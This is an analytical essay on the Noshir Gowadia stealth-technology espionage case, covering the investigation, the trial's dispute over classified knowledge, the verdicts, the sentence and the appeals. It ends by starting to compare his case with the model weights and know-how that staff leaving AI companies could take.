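The low payments might mean that the Chinese did not think much of the work. They might equally mean that his contacts bargained well, or that they were withholding money until they knew the nozzle worked and he was arrested before then. Without Chinese records of the payments, there is no good way to choose between these explanations.

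### What China gained

The public evidence suggests that Chinese engineers tested a nozzle, or at least a model of one, because Gowadia supported tests and analysed test data. It is unknown whether they tested a small model in a wind tunnel or a full-sized nozzle on a running engine. The published accounts of the trial do not identify the missile, and neither the district court nor the Justice Department claimed that China had put the nozzle into service. The department described the exhaust system as "capable of" making a missile resistant to heat-seeking weapons, but the only performance estimate it described was Gowadia's own.

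Some journalists went further and connected him with Chinese aircraft. StrategyPage's *Intelligence* (2011) claimed that his technology "would also be essential" for the J-20, the stealth fighter that China had just unveiled, but gave no evidence that the J-20's designers had used it. The Associated Press reported only that the J-20 had made a test flight in Chengdu two weeks before the sentencing, and that prosecutors said Gowadia had spoken there in 2003 on classified stealth technology. Chengdu is a centre of Chinese fighter design, so the shared location is weak evidence of a link between the aircraft and his lecture. That lecture is also very probably the presentation over which the jury acquitted him. A nozzle for a small, expendable missile engine would in any case need extensive rework to suit a fighter.

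The claim that China learned how to defeat the B-2 is also weaker than it first appears. In 2006 unnamed American officials told Gertz that the loss was extremely damaging because it would give China key secrets about the bomber. But the two espionage convictions over China concerned a Chinese missile, and the B-2 lock-on figures that led to convictions went to Switzerland, Israel and Germany. Gowadia admitted in writing that his experience on the B-2 shaped what he taught, and Chinese engineers could have inferred something from his teaching about how American designers hide heat. They would have gained less from this than from measurements of the bomber, and nobody has shown publicly how much they inferred.

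The lock-on prediction may have been more useful than it looked, because Chinese engineers could have used it to calculate the threshold of the American missile's seeker. That threshold is E = I × t / R², where R is the predicted lock-on range and I is the radiant intensity of the Chinese missile, which they could measure themselves. They could then have estimated how close an American missile would have to get to any of their other aircraft to lock on. This would have worked only if Gowadia had used a real figure for the threshold in his prediction.

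Klein argued that Gowadia had given the Chinese nothing of value. He told the jury that the nozzle "doesn't do anything" that Gowadia's e-mails promised, and that Gowadia was content to let the Chinese think they were getting more. Gowadia was short of money and may well have oversold his work, but this is less plausible for the nozzle than for the prediction. The Chinese had a test facility where they could find out whether an exhaust ran cooler, but they could not easily check what he told them about an American seeker. They also kept paying for his travel until June 2005, three months after the "Answers" file, which would be odd if they had caught him misleading them. The jury did not have to decide whether the nozzle worked to reach a verdict on the espionage counts.

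At sentencing, Nakakuni, a prosecutor, said that "the full damage of his activities may never be known". American analysts might one day recognise the nozzle on a Chinese missile, but they would find it much harder to tell whether Chinese engineers had learned from Gowadia how to run a better test or which designs were not worth trying.

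## How Gowadia was found out and what was in his house

The government periodically reinvestigates people who hold a security clearance, but it stops when the clearance ends, as Gowadia's did in 1997. Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in August 1995, required people with access to classified information to let investigators obtain their financial, credit and foreign travel records during their access and for three years afterwards. Investigators could use this consent only on specific grounds, such as credible information that someone was passing secrets to a foreign power or had unexplained wealth. If Gowadia gave this consent, it ran out in 2000, two years before the Swiss fax and three years before his first trip to China.

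Other rules worked only if Gowadia came forward. Secrecy agreements of the period required signers to confirm officially that a recipient was authorised before sharing classified information. The State Department reviews an export of technical data when the exporter applies for a licence, and Gowadia exported without one. No published account mentions a security check on him between 1997 and the FBI's first inquiry. That left the controls on every traveller and taxpayer, such as customs inspections, currency declarations and tax returns.

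### The start of the investigation

It is unclear when the FBI first took an interest in Gowadia. Sorenson told the jury that an intelligence inquiry opened in 1999. But Dooley (2009), in *Judge to rule on spy case evidence*, reported that agents had investigated him for nearly two years before his arrest, or since about the end of 2003. Both dates can be right if the 1999 inquiry lapsed or stayed small, though nobody has confirmed this publicly.

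What prompted the investigation is just as unclear. Kidwell wrote that Gowadia's activities surfaced after he had marketed his services aggressively, but she did not identify who noticed. In 2005 John Pike, director of the defence policy group GlobalSecurity.org, told the Honolulu Star-Bulletin that publicity like the *Jane's* article could have alerted the government. That article came out in 2004, probably too late to have done so. On 24 March of that year Thatcher Mohajerin, the FBI agent in charge of the case, told a customs inspector that Gowadia was already the target of an investigation into overseas sales of stealth technology.

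*Order Denying Defendant Noshir S. Gowadia's Motion to Suppress Statements* (Gillmor, 2009), by the judge who handled the case before trial, is the source for that conversation and the fullest account of the early investigation. It also describes an earlier encounter on 12 August 2003, when Gowadia came home from his first trip to China and declared $15,000 in cash at Honolulu airport. Because of the declaration, inspectors questioned him further. He said he had spent five days in Singapore and seven in China to buy an antique desk, had not bought it, and was bringing the money back. They searched his hand luggage, found nothing of interest and let him go.

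Boylan, citing the 2006 indictment, put the sum declared for the desk at $10,000. If both accounts describe the same event, Gillmor's figure is probably more accurate, since Gowadia had filled in a customs form. Gillmor's figure also matches the fee Gowadia allegedly received for one of his presentations in China, so the cash the inspectors saw may have been that payment. Carrying the cash was legal once he had declared it, and the inspectors had no evidence that his story was false.

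### The container from Singapore

In mid-March 2004 customs officers identified a container of furniture that Gowadia had shipped from Singapore to his home on Maui. Customs software gives each container a risk score, and inspectors treat anything above 100 as high. This one scored 744, among the highest that the chief inspector, Creighton Goldsmith, had seen. The score was high mainly because Gowadia had never appeared in the system as the recipient of a shipment and the software did not recognise the name "Tomlinson Collection" on the shipping papers.

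Gillmor attributed the inspection to the score, but the officers also had information that the FBI was interested in Gowadia. Goldsmith called Mohajerin more than a week before the container landed. The FBI therefore already suspected Gowadia when it got evidence from the container.

The container arrived on 3 April. Inspectors X-rayed it on 8 April and saw a dense object among the furniture. The object turned out to be a box of documents. The headings in Gillmor's order date this search to 29 March, when the container was still at sea. According to a summary by the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, Mohajerin's later affidavit described an 18-inch stack of papers, which would be about 4,500 sheets of ordinary office paper.

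The box held sales contracts, papers on suppressing aircraft heat, and Gowadia's résumé, which included his work on the B-2. Some of the papers suggested he had helped Australia protect its C-130 transports. Others were proposals to Israel, Singapore and Indonesia for military aircraft such as the C-130 and the F-16 fighter. Charles Beckwith, an FBI agent who had been an Air Force officer, thought some of the technology was still classified. An Air Force officer told Mohajerin that the material contained Secret or Top Secret information.

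Later in 2004 the State Department's export control office determined that ten of the documents fell under the arms export rules and needed a licence. Investigators now had a possible offence that did not depend on the papers being secret. Gowadia later disputed some of the licensing evidence, claiming that a man whose opinion the affidavit cited had never seen the documents in question. The district court did not decide whether he was right.

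The papers dated from 1995 to 1999, so some came from the last years of Gowadia's clearance. They were being shipped into the United States. Unless he had produced all of them in Singapore, he or someone else had already taken some out of the country without being stopped. Customs officers copied the documents and sent the container on to Maui.

### Three searches at Honolulu airport

On the morning of 19 April 2004, customs inspector Eduardo Meza checked passengers' passports one by one at gate 31 until he found Gowadia. Gowadia said he was flying to Singapore to present designs for protecting commercial aircraft from missiles, and described himself as one of the principal developers of the B-2. He also asked about his container, which he said held antique furniture.

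Meza searched Gowadia's hand luggage and found more documents on protecting aircraft from missiles. They resembled the ones in the container but dated from 2003 and 2004, so Gowadia was still producing or using such material. When an agent asked about presentations on the F-16, Gowadia said he had already helped Singapore with its F-16 programme. The officers copied everything, returned the originals and let him board.

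Three days later, on 22 April, Air Force Lieutenant Colonel William Oetting judged that the copies contained Secret information. That same day, Wong allegedly met Gowadia in Hong Kong and got him into mainland China without a passport stamp. It is not publicly known whether Gowadia took the papers with him. The officers at the gate could not have determined the classification of technical documents during the twenty-five-minute search, and Gowadia was abroad by the time an expert did.

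The search on his return was more thorough. Gowadia boarded a flight from Singapore on 29 April, and agents searched his carry-on luggage when he reached the United States, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order Denying Defendant Noshir S. Gowadia's Motion for Disclosure of FISA Applications* (2009). The agents acted under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets a secret court authorise searches in intelligence cases if a judge finds probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. The application remains secret, so outsiders cannot tell what the FBI knew about China by then.

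The agents copied the hard drive of his laptop and went through handwritten notes, articles and brochures on missile technology. Mohajerin said in his affidavit that the laptop contained information at all three levels of classification. The FBI also found e-mails to people abroad that it believed broke the export law. The e-mails referred to codes used by NASA and to the designs of the B-2 and the F-5E, a Northrop fighter.

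Inspectors searched Gowadia at the gate in April 2004, yet he brought technical papers to the airport again seven weeks later, on 7 June. Inspectors stopped him before a flight to Hong Kong via Tokyo. He was angry at first and asked for a supervisor. His shoulder bag held graphs and presentations on protecting the C-130, which he said were for a talk in London on a later trip. He said he was going on holiday to Australia, Singapore and Hong Kong, but his itinerary listed Taiwan instead of Australia. Neither list included mainland China, but according to the indictment, he toured the test facility in Beijing on 23 June.

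He also told the inspectors that the government had given him its highest security clearance, and that he had helped the "NSA" catch fugitives. That clearance had ended seven years earlier. The inspectors again copied the papers and let him fly.

### The financial trail

According to the FBI's *Stealing Stealth Secrets* (2006), a team of analysts in Honolulu worked through the records that Mohajerin had collected, including bank statements, tax records and credit statements. They found connections between transactions that investigators might have missed, which suggested new lines of inquiry. One analyst, who was also a lawyer, examined deleted documents from Gowadia's computer, including letters to people he had contacted. The letters helped to prove the illegal transmission of classified information, which the bureau called one of the hardest things to prove in an espionage case.

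Mohajerin said of the team, "We simply wouldn't have had a case without it." The FBI published the article partly to advertise these teams, so his praise should be treated with some caution, but the tax evidence at trial suggests that the financial records were useful. Gowadia reported $17,444 in income for 2002, a year in which Mohajerin counted more than $250,000 in wire transfers from Switzerland and Australia. Susan Mitsuyoshi of the Internal Revenue Service testified that he paid $6,455 in tax for that year and should have paid $54,333, according to the district court. He had reported owing nothing for 2001, and she calculated that he owed $41,400. Gowadia replied that she had left out his business expenses, but he gave the court no evidence of them beyond his own notes.

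These two tax years came before Gowadia's first trip to China. The records could show that he was earning money abroad and hiding it, but not that he was selling secrets. At least some of the money was presumably payment for his work for the Australian government. The Liechtenstein records of China's payments arrived only after his indictment, so they cannot have led the FBI to him.

Mohajerin's affidavit also mentioned Gowadia's multi-million-dollar house, which was weaker evidence. Boylan and Perez found in county records that the couple had bought the land for $330,000 in 1999 and borrowed $2.9 million in 2005. They had also made money on a house they bought for $350,000 and sold for $575,000 less than three years later, in October 2003. The same records date the new house to 2002, which is hard to reconcile with a building contract signed in 2003 unless the entry refers to an earlier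 stage of the work. The expensive house was a reason to check his income, but it looked suspicious only because of the tax returns.

The affidavit also drew on copies of his sales e-mails, which the FBI received in 2005. The criminal complaint mentioned wiretaps, but the published accounts do not identify anything the FBI learned from them.

### Eighteen months before an arrest

Agents arrested Gowadia on 26 October 2005, almost eighteen months after copying his laptop. He kept travelling to China in the meantime. The sources give at least approximate dates for four of his six trips: summer 2003, April 2004, June 2004 and, for the last, June 2005. Between two and four trips came after agents had copied the laptop. The April 2004 trip began after the first airport search, at the gate, so at least three of the six followed that search.

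He also kept working after the FBI obtained his hard drive. The "Answers" file, for which the jury convicted him of espionage, is dated 20 March 2005, nearly eleven months later. It is not publicly known when the FBI learned of that file.

No one in the government has publicly explained why the arrest took so long. Gillmor ruled that officers did not have probable cause at the time of any of the airport inspections, so they could not lawfully have arrested him at the gate. This included the June 2004 inspection, although the Air Force had by then judged the papers from April to be Secret. Her ruling doesn't cover the sixteen months between that inspection and his arrest. The State Department's finding came in 2004 and the sales e-mails in 2005, but no official has said that the FBI was waiting for either.

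Mohajerin gave a reason for the last two weeks of the delay, between the search of Gowadia's house and his arrest. He testified that he had neither the authority nor the desire to arrest Gowadia during the interviews, Dooley reported. "He was giving us really good intelligence," Mohajerin said.

### The search and the interviews

Agents argued that the evidence was likely to be in Gowadia's house because he ran his business from there. Gillmor issued a warrant on 13 October 2005, and they searched the house the same day. His wife, Cheryl, told the Associated Press that agents in riot gear arrived with guns drawn, and that she first thought they had come for a man building a pond in the back yard (The Washington Times, 2008).

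During the search, two agents interviewed Gowadia for about six hours. He denied having any classified material. The next day they asked him about documents with classification markings taken from his house. He then wrote the first of his admissions, in which he said he had disclosed secrets to impress customers.

The second interview began in a coffee shop, where nobody could discuss classified information, and moved to the Maui police station. On 16 October Gowadia flew to Honolulu at the government's expense, and he had seven more interviews at the FBI office there between 17 and 24 October. The lengths McKeown gave for the nine interviews total 58 to 65 hours. Gowadia signed a form setting out his rights each time, acknowledged at the Honolulu interviews that he was free to leave, and wrote more than seventy pages of notes by hand.

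In one of these notes he described helping China to design a stealthy cruise missile and wrote, "What I did was espionage and treason". He named the B-2, the F-18, an attack aircraft called the A-12, and TSSAM, an American cruise missile, as sources of his technical knowledge. TSSAM is the most relevant to his work for China, because if he had already worked on a cruise missile, he could draw on that experience as well as what he knew about the exhaust of a large bomber.

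Gowadia wrote that he was confessing "so that I can correct the harm I have caused" and retire. He seems not to have expected prison. When the agents moved him to a cheaper hotel after the treason statement, he joked that they were like the Chinese, who had done the same once they got what they wanted. The joke is weak evidence against his lawyer's later claim that the Chinese gained nothing of value from him.

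Gowadia later said that threats had led him to confess, but Gillmor rejected that claim before the trial. Even a voluntary confession can be inaccurate, and Gowadia often exaggerated. Boylan reported that he had told a neighbour his IQ was 220. He may also have exaggerated the value of the secrets he gave away. But the agents had evidence for his admission that he kept classified material, because they had found it in his house.

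### The papers

Kidwell said agents seized 500 pounds of evidence, which filled 40 boxes and included six computers and numerous thumb drives. Much of the material was probably innocent, and Cheryl Gowadia said the agents also took family photographs. In a preliminary check, Air Force reviewers found that a large amount was "classified, potentially classified and/or stamped classified", which could include papers that later turned out not to be secret. No published account gives the number of documents that were classified, or the number covered by the single count of unlawful retention on which the jury convicted Gowadia.

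Kidwell also mentioned foreign classified documents but did not name the country. They may have come from Gowadia's work for Australia, since the C-130J programme was classified.

According to the complaint, the American documents dated from Gowadia's years at Northrop up to his contract work at Los Alamos in the early 1990s. According to McKeown, the items agents seized included classified charts on signature suppression, a document from which Gowadia had cut the word "secret", and others that he had "cut up and modified" to conceal their source. Mohajerin wrote that he had seen graphs and other technical information that Gowadia had apparently traced from classified documents.

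Removing the word "secret" from a document makes it look harmless to a customer or a customs inspector, though it remains classified. The removal is also hard to explain innocently, because an engineer might keep an old report after forgetting about it, but he can't cut off its marking without knowing he has it.

An engineer can remember for decades that a flatter outlet cools the exhaust faster, or that a bomber's lock-on range is a certain number of miles, but he is much less likely to remember a curve accurately enough to redraw it and read values from it. A traced graph preserves those values without the original's markings, and Gowadia could have made one only with the original in front of him. The traced charts were probably useful to him because they recorded values he could not remember.

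Some of the material may have come from outside Gowadia's speciality, which was heat. Gertz reported that a computer file from the house contained the radar cross-sections of the B-1 bomber, the F-15 fighter and an American air-launched cruise missile. A radar cross-section measures how strongly an object reflects radar. Rough public estimates of such figures exist, so the file's importance depends on whether its values came from secret measurements. Gertz did not make this clear.

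How the papers left secure premises is unknown. Neither court described or dated their removal, and Northrop declined to comment after the arrest. The documents came from two separate periods of work, so he probably removed them on more than one occasion. They also travelled at least once after that, because he didn't move from New Mexico to Maui until 1999. There is no public sign that Northrop or Los Alamos noticed anything missing. He signed his debriefing form in 1984, but nobody has said whether anyone checked what he still held or whether the papers were already at his home by then.

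Gowadia probably did not rely on memory alone, since he had these papers in his house and admitted using such material in his business. But the papers do not prove that he consulted them for the Chinese nozzle, and no published account matches a document from the house to a particular sentence in the "Answers" file.

The FBI built its case from a box of papers in a container, the contents of a laptop, e-mails, wire transfers and tax returns, which limits what anyone can learn about the work Gowadia did from memory. If he stood beside a test rig in China and told an engineer why a nozzle was running hot, the conversation left no such record, and the FBI would have had to learn of it from someone in the room.

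## The trial and the dispute over which knowledge was secret

Gowadia's trial began in Honolulu in April 2010, four and a half years after his arrest. The FBI had his e-mails, computer files and travel records, so his lawyers could not plausibly deny that he had written to the Swiss or worked on the Chinese nozzle. They argued instead that he had given China only unclassified information, according to the Associated Press (2011). Much of the trial therefore concerned whether the information he had passed on was classified.

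Jurors must have found the testimony hard to follow. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser counted 39 days of "often very technical testimony", while the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii counted 41 days of trial in all. Gowadia later complained that his lawyers had not demanded jurors with "familiarity of the subjects". The court answered that he was entitled to an impartial jury drawn from a fair cross-section of the community, not to a jury of specialists.

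### The defence and the replies it met

In his broadest argument, Gowadia testified that nobody could classify basic physics and that the information he had sent was already in the open literature. He told the jury that some of it came from work for a doctoral student's thesis and from a textbook he was writing, which used charts from students at Purdue University. He later said that what he gave China was based on a student's class project. This is plausible, since he had taught at American universities. If a student can draw and publish a chart of how a hot jet mixes with cold air, sending the same chart to China can hardly injure the United States.

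But prosecutors had Gowadia's written admission, which McKeown quoted, that he had shared with China technical knowledge gained on American systems. The admission contradicts the claim that the material came only from academic work, though some of it still could have. A student's name on a chart would not settle the matter either, because a teacher who has worked on secret aircraft can, without mentioning a classified number, choose the problem and steer the student away from shapes he knows will fail. The chart might then be public even if the reason for choosing it was secret.

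Gowadia disputed his confession, saying agents had threatened him with the death penalty and with the arrest of his wife, son and daughter. He said one agent laughed that the courts would eventually clear the family, but only after the case had ruined them. Judge Gillmor heard evidence on this over six days before the trial and did not believe him. Two agents testified that nobody had mentioned arrest or the death penalty in any interview. Gowadia repeated the claim to the jury, saying he had told the agents "things which are not completely correct". This is a weak retraction, since a statement that is not completely correct can still be mostly true.

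His second, better argument relied on the ownership condition in the executive order on classification. Gowadia said he had devised the nozzle information after officials ended his access to the secret programmes, and that the government had not paid for it. The nozzle was for a Chinese missile, so its design can't have come from an American file. A former engineer must keep what he learned on secret work secret for life, but that duty doesn't cover everything he thinks of afterwards.

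New work can include information that was already secret. If Gowadia predicted the lock-on range from a secret figure for the American missile's sensitivity, the prediction was his own, but the order still covered the figure. It is much less clear whether the order would cover a design choice based on years of seeing what worked rather than on a particular number. Neither published opinion resolves this. When Gowadia raised ownership again after his appeal, the district court held only that he had argued the point to the jury, lost, and not raised it on appeal.

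A third argument concerned the B-2 figures. Gowadia's lawyers had argued in 2006 that the data came from flight tests three years after he left the programme, so he could have offered at most an educated guess. At trial he testified that Northrop had not yet built the bomber when he worked on it, so he had never had access to its radar or infrared signature. He said the lock-on figures were his own guesses and inventions, and that he and his colleagues had designed the aircraft "strictly for detection", without considering lock-on. He told the jury that nobody could use the figures to harm a bomber that relies on evading radar.

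Sorenson, the prosecutor, called this last claim "clearly ludicrous" and said that foreign governments could use the information to develop ways to counter the B-2. In August 2006, the court had already rejected the argument that the charges should be dismissed because Gowadia could not possibly have had classified information to give.

There is good reason to doubt the argument about dates, because designers must predict an aircraft's signature long before it flies in order to choose between exhaust designs, and those predictions can be classified just as measurements can. Gowadia also kept his clearance until 1997, eight years after the first flight, although nobody has shown that he saw B-2 test data in that time. His distinction between detection and lock-on doesn't help him much either, because an exhaust that reduces the heat the aircraft gives off shortens both ranges. In his letter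 to the Swiss official, he had also described his success in suppressing the bomber's infrared signature, which he told the jury was meaningless.

His testimony about the Air Force's classification guide also appeared inconsistent. On 30 June he accepted that the guide listed the B-2 information as classified, although he said he had not thought it was. On 20 July he said that the original guide listed the lock-on range as unclassified and that, as he read it, the current one still did. He may have been thinking of different entries on the two days.

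The district court concluded that the jury "necessarily rejected" Gowadia's account of the B-2 figures. That conclusion is sound for his claim that he invented them, because jurors could hardly have convicted him of disclosing defence information they believed he had made up. It is less certain for his claim that they were educated guesses. Jurors could have accepted that he was estimating and still thought him guilty, because a lead designer's guess might be close enough to the secret value to be useful to an enemy.

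Gowadia's last technical argument was that the nozzle served no purpose. He testified on 2 July that heat suppression is unimportant for cruise missiles because they have small engines and fly low, and that "all of our cruise missiles have round nozzles". Colonel Roger Vincent, a US Air Force combat pilot who had flown the F-15, countered that his training for cruise missile threats included using the heat-seeking AIM-9 missile. Sorenson made the same point to reporters after the verdict, and added that China would not have wanted a stealthy cruise missile if heat-seeking weapons could not hit an ordinary one.

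Vincent's evidence that pilots train to attack cruise missiles with heat-seeking weapons indicated that a cooler exhaust has some value. It did not show that a rectangular nozzle was the right way to cool the exhaust, and Gowadia may have had a point there, because a flattened outlet reduces thrust and adds weight. But he was also telling the jury to disregard the threat from heat-seeking missiles, although in his own file "Answers" he had predicted how the modified Chinese missile would fare against one of the AIM-9 class.

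### What he could say about classification

Several of these arguments were, in effect, claims that the government had been wrong to call the information secret, and a ruling the year before the trial restricted such claims. In a memorandum filed on 6 March 2009, prosecutors argued that neither judges nor defendants may review or contest the executive branch's classification decisions. Gowadia's lawyers replied that he should be able to contest them, either at the trial or at an earlier hearing on how to handle the classified evidence.

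Gillmor ruled on 20 March that Gowadia could not challenge the classification decisions or argue at trial that officials should not have classified the information. He could still rebut each element of the crimes, for example by arguing that what he disclosed was not "information relating to the national defense".

Officials decide whether a fact is Secret, but under the Espionage Act, jurors decide whether it relates to the national defence. Gowadia could therefore argue that a piece of physics did not relate to the national defence because it appeared in textbooks, but he could not use the same textbooks to argue that the Air Force should never have classified it.

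The permitted argument succeeded in an older case, *United States v. Heine* (1945), in which a federal appeals court reversed the espionage conviction of a man who had sent Germany reports on American aviation compiled from public sources. Heine's material was available to anyone who cared to collect it, but much of what an experienced engineer knows is not, even if it is ordinary within his profession.

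The ruling therefore matters most to a "general knowledge" defence when nothing has been published, because the engineer has no textbook to show the jury. If he says that any competent designer knows which shapes fail, the colleagues who could confirm it may hold clearances and be unable to explain how they know. He must also persuade jurors with no technical background that something the Air Force treats as Secret is unrelated to national defence.

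After the trial, Gowadia argued that he was one of the "best in the world" and so knew better than Vincent or Joseph Williams, an Air Force investigator, whether material was classified. Claiming such rare expertise made it less plausible that his knowledge was general.

Gowadia nevertheless testified to much of what the ruling seemed to forbid. "The things you have classified are prohibited from classification," he told the court on 23 July 2010. The district court later treated such testimony as proof that the jury had considered his reading of the executive order and rejected it. That conclusion is questionable, because jurors could meaningfully reject his reading only if they were free to accept it, and neither published opinion shows what the trial judge, Susan Oki Mollway, told them about that.

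No appeals court reviewed Gillmor's ruling. Gowadia's lawyers challenged it in thirteen pages of their opening brief, then withdrew the argument on 17 February 2014, the day before the hearing. The opinions do not explain why. The appeal therefore did not decide whether a defendant in his position may contest classification.

Gowadia's son Ashton told reporters at the sentencing that the jury had not been able to see classified documents that would have cleared his father. He said the defence would present them on appeal. McKeown based her opinion on public filings and did not discuss any such documents. Outsiders can't judge the claim without knowing what the documents were.

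### The verdict

The October 2007 indictment contained 21 counts. Prosecutors later dropped counts 5, 16, 17 and 18, which left 17 counts for the jury. On 9 August 2010 the jury convicted Gowadia on 14 and acquitted him on three. The table is based on the district court's 2015 order. Sections 793(e) and 794(a) are parts of the Espionage Act.

| Count | Charge | Subject | Verdict | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
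| 1 | Conspiracy | Unlicensed exports to China | Guilty | 5 years |
| 2 | Arms Export Control Act | Nozzle services and technical data for China | Guilty | 20 years |
| 3, 4 | Section 793(e) | Exhaust presentation of July 2003 and its slides | Not guilty | None |
| 6 | Section 794(a) | "studyresults" presentation | Guilty | 32 years |
| 7 | Section 794(a) | File on how shape affects the flow | Not guilty | None |
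| 8 | Section 794(a) | "Answers" file | Guilty | 32 years |
| 9, 10, 11 | Section 793(e) | B-2 information sent to Switzerland, Israel and Germany | Guilty | 10 years each |
| 12, 13, 14 | Arms Export Control Act | Unlicensed exports in the same three messages | Guilty | 20 years each |
| 15 | Section 793(e) | Keeping defence documents | Guilty | 10 years |
| 19 | Money laundering | Proceeds of count 2 | Guilty | 10 years |
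| 20, 21 | False tax returns | Income for 2001 and 2002 | Guilty | 3 years each |

All the terms run at the same time. The three acquittals concern only two pieces of work, because counts 3 and 4 covered a single presentation.

The last three counts were not about secrecy. According to Courthouse News, prosecutors presented evidence that Gowadia controlled three entities to hide his foreign income, including a fake children's charity in Liechtenstein. He denied this under cross-examination. The money laundering count depended on count 2, so it would have failed if the jury had thought the work for China was legal.

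### The four items that went to China

Prosecutors charged the exhaust presentation, the flow file, "studyresults" and "Answers" as four separate disclosures to China, and said that all four were classified Secret. The jurors convicted on only two, so they probably did not simply defer to the Air Force on what was secret.

One possible explanation for the split is that the jury convicted Gowadia for disclosing results about particular weapons but not for sharing general expertise. Judging by their titles and the published descriptions, the two items that led to acquittals were a general lecture on advanced exhaust systems and a general analysis of how shape affects a flow. The other two contained results about particular weapons. In "studyresults" Gowadia assessed the redesigned Chinese nozzle, and in "Answers" he predicted the missile's infrared signature and the range at which an American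 missile could lock on to it. The B-2 convictions fit this explanation too, since a lock-on range is also specific information.

Both acquittals were for the more general items among the four Chinese ones, but chance alone would produce that result one time in six. The three B-2 messages add little evidence because they resembled one another, and jurors would naturally have treated them alike. Judging a document by its title is also risky. Prosecutors alleged that the July 2003 slides contained classified information, and the public cannot check how general they were.

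Other explanations fit the verdicts equally well. Prosecutors had to prove that Gowadia showed those slides or sent that attachment, and their evidence may have been thinner for some items than for others. They also had to prove his state of mind, for example that he had reason to believe the information would benefit China. An assessment of China's own nozzle shows this almost by itself, while a general analysis of flow might not. If that explains the verdicts, the specific items led to convictions because they were plainly useful to China, not because they were more secret than the rest. Jurors who disagree also sometimes compromise. The jurors in this case gave no reasons, and an acquittal means only that prosecutors failed to prove some part of the charge.

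The verdict also fits poorly with Gowadia's argument that he owned whatever he created after his debriefing. The two files that led to convictions were about a Chinese missile with a nozzle he had designed long after leaving Northrop. If the jurors had accepted his argument, they should have acquitted him on those files. They may instead have thought that the files contained older American information, or that new work could relate to the national defence whoever had created it.

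The acquittals also did not make the general work lawful. The jury convicted Gowadia on Count 2, which covered the design, development, testing and analysis of the nozzle as a whole. An analysis of how shape affects the flow could easily have been part of the same unlicensed service. Even if the jurors did distinguish between expertise and results, they did so only for espionage, and an engineer who shared only expertise could still have gone to prison under the export law.

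### The sentence and the appeal

Mollway sentenced Gowadia to 32 years in prison on 24 January 2011. Sorenson had asked for life. The judge said, "He broke his oath of loyalty to this country," the Associated Press reported. She expected him to be in his late eighties on release if he earned credit for good behaviour.

Only counts 6 and 8, which concerned "studyresults" and "Answers", brought 32-year terms. No other count brought more than 20 years, so the length of the sentence depended on those two, although a judge could in principle have made shorter terms run consecutively. The sentence was severe compared with those in two other cases involving China. Chi Mak, an engineer for a defence contractor, received 24 years in 2008 for conspiring to export defence technology. Dongfan "Greg" Chung, another engineer, received more than 15 years in 2010 for economic espionage and other crimes.

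On appeal Gowadia contested the jury instructions and, on procedural grounds, his confession. Officers who arrest someone must bring that person before a magistrate judge without unnecessary delay, and courts generally exclude confessions made during an unreasonable delay. A federal statute makes an exception for voluntary confessions made within six hours of "arrest or other detention". Gowadia argued that those words covered his nine interviews, so agents should have taken him before a judge long before 26 October 2005.

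McKeown, writing for a three-judge panel, rejected this in July 2014. She held that the statute limits the exclusion of confessions and does not give people a new right to see a judge before their arrest. She left open whether "other detention" might have a separate meaning in an extreme case, because these interviews were not detention under any reading. Gowadia had driven himself to the police station, ended sessions when he was tired and gone back to his hotel at night, and agents had repeatedly told him he could leave. He did not argue on appeal that his statements were involuntary.

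Without the confession, prosecutors would still have had the seized papers, e-mails and bank records in evidence. But they would have lost the statement that most directly connected Gowadia's work for China with American programmes, and his story about student projects would have been harder to rebut.

Gowadia argued that the trial judge's instructions had relieved prosecutors of having to prove that his exports were outside the public domain. McKeown compared the case with Chi Mak's, in which the judge had told jurors to accept as true that two documents contained information required to design or produce military items, but also that information in the public domain cannot be technical data. The appeals court upheld those instructions in 2012. McKeown thought the instructions in Gowadia's case were arguably even clearer, because the judge had listed the public-domain requirement among the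 things prosecutors had to prove on each export count.

The conviction on count 2 comes closest to settling whether Gowadia sold general knowledge. To convict, the jurors had to be sure that the services and data he exported to China were not in the public domain. The public domain covers only information that is published and generally available, so a technique that most exhaust designers know but nobody has written down would fall outside it. The verdict therefore does not show that his knowledge was unusual or had come from the B-2.

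### The 2015 decision and his present status

In September 2014, two months after losing the appeal, Gowadia asked the district court to set aside his conviction. He listed at least sixteen grounds. Some repeated his technical arguments from the trial, while others concerned matters such as the search warrant, bail, the confession and his tax returns. Mollway denied the motion on 5 October 2015 without a hearing. A prisoner using this procedure generally can't reargue points he has already lost, or raise new ones that he could have raised on appeal. He can still argue that his lawyers were ineffective, but he must show that they performed badly and that the result would probably have been different otherwise. Gowadia could show neither, and Mollway also refused him permission to appeal.

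Her decision was thus mostly about procedure, and it adds little on where public physics ends and secret design begins. According to her first footnote, officials decided that one page of Gowadia's motion contained classified information, so the court locked the original away and released a copy with five lines blacked out. By then he had spent nearly nine years in custody, without the papers that the FBI had taken from his house. He may have taken the five lines from something he saw while preparing for trial, or he may have remembered them, which seizing his papers could not prevent.

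Reports conflict on Gowadia's current sentence and where he is held. *Američki B-2 bombarder učinio je nevidljivim, a onda tajnu prodao Kini* (tportal, June 2026), a Croatian news article based on one in *Popular Mechanics*, says he is still serving 32 years at the highest-security federal prison, in Florence, Colorado. Other reports, citing the court docket and the federal prison service's inmate locator, say that a judge reduced his sentence to 27 years on 22 August 2024 and that he moved in 2025 to a prison medical centre in Springfield, Missouri. They give no reason for the reduction.

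The reported release date, 28 October 2028, supports the lower figure of 27 years. Federal prisoners can earn up to 54 days off for each year of their sentence. A 27-year term that began with the arrest on 26 October 2005 would end on 25 October 2032, and the full credit of 1,458 days would move that to 28 October 2028. The same calculation for a 32-year term gives a date at the end of January 2033. The sentence was therefore very probably reduced. Gowadia, now 82, would be 84 when he leaves prison.

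## What departing staff can take from AI companies

A researcher who leaves an AI company could take model weights, other files or algorithmic know-how. The weights are the numbers that make a model work, and they are stored in one or more very large files. Other files include source code, test results, chip designs and internal documents. Algorithmic know-how is knowledge of how to train and run AI models well, including which methods failed, and a researcher can take it without copying anything. Gowadia took papers and know-how, but nothing equivalent to the weights, because a finished bomber can't be copied the way a file can.

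Anthropic put more of its early security effort into protecting its model weights than into anything else, according to its head of security, Clinton, in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Nine months after joining, he said he probably spent almost half his time thinking about "protecting that one file".

### What controls on model weights do

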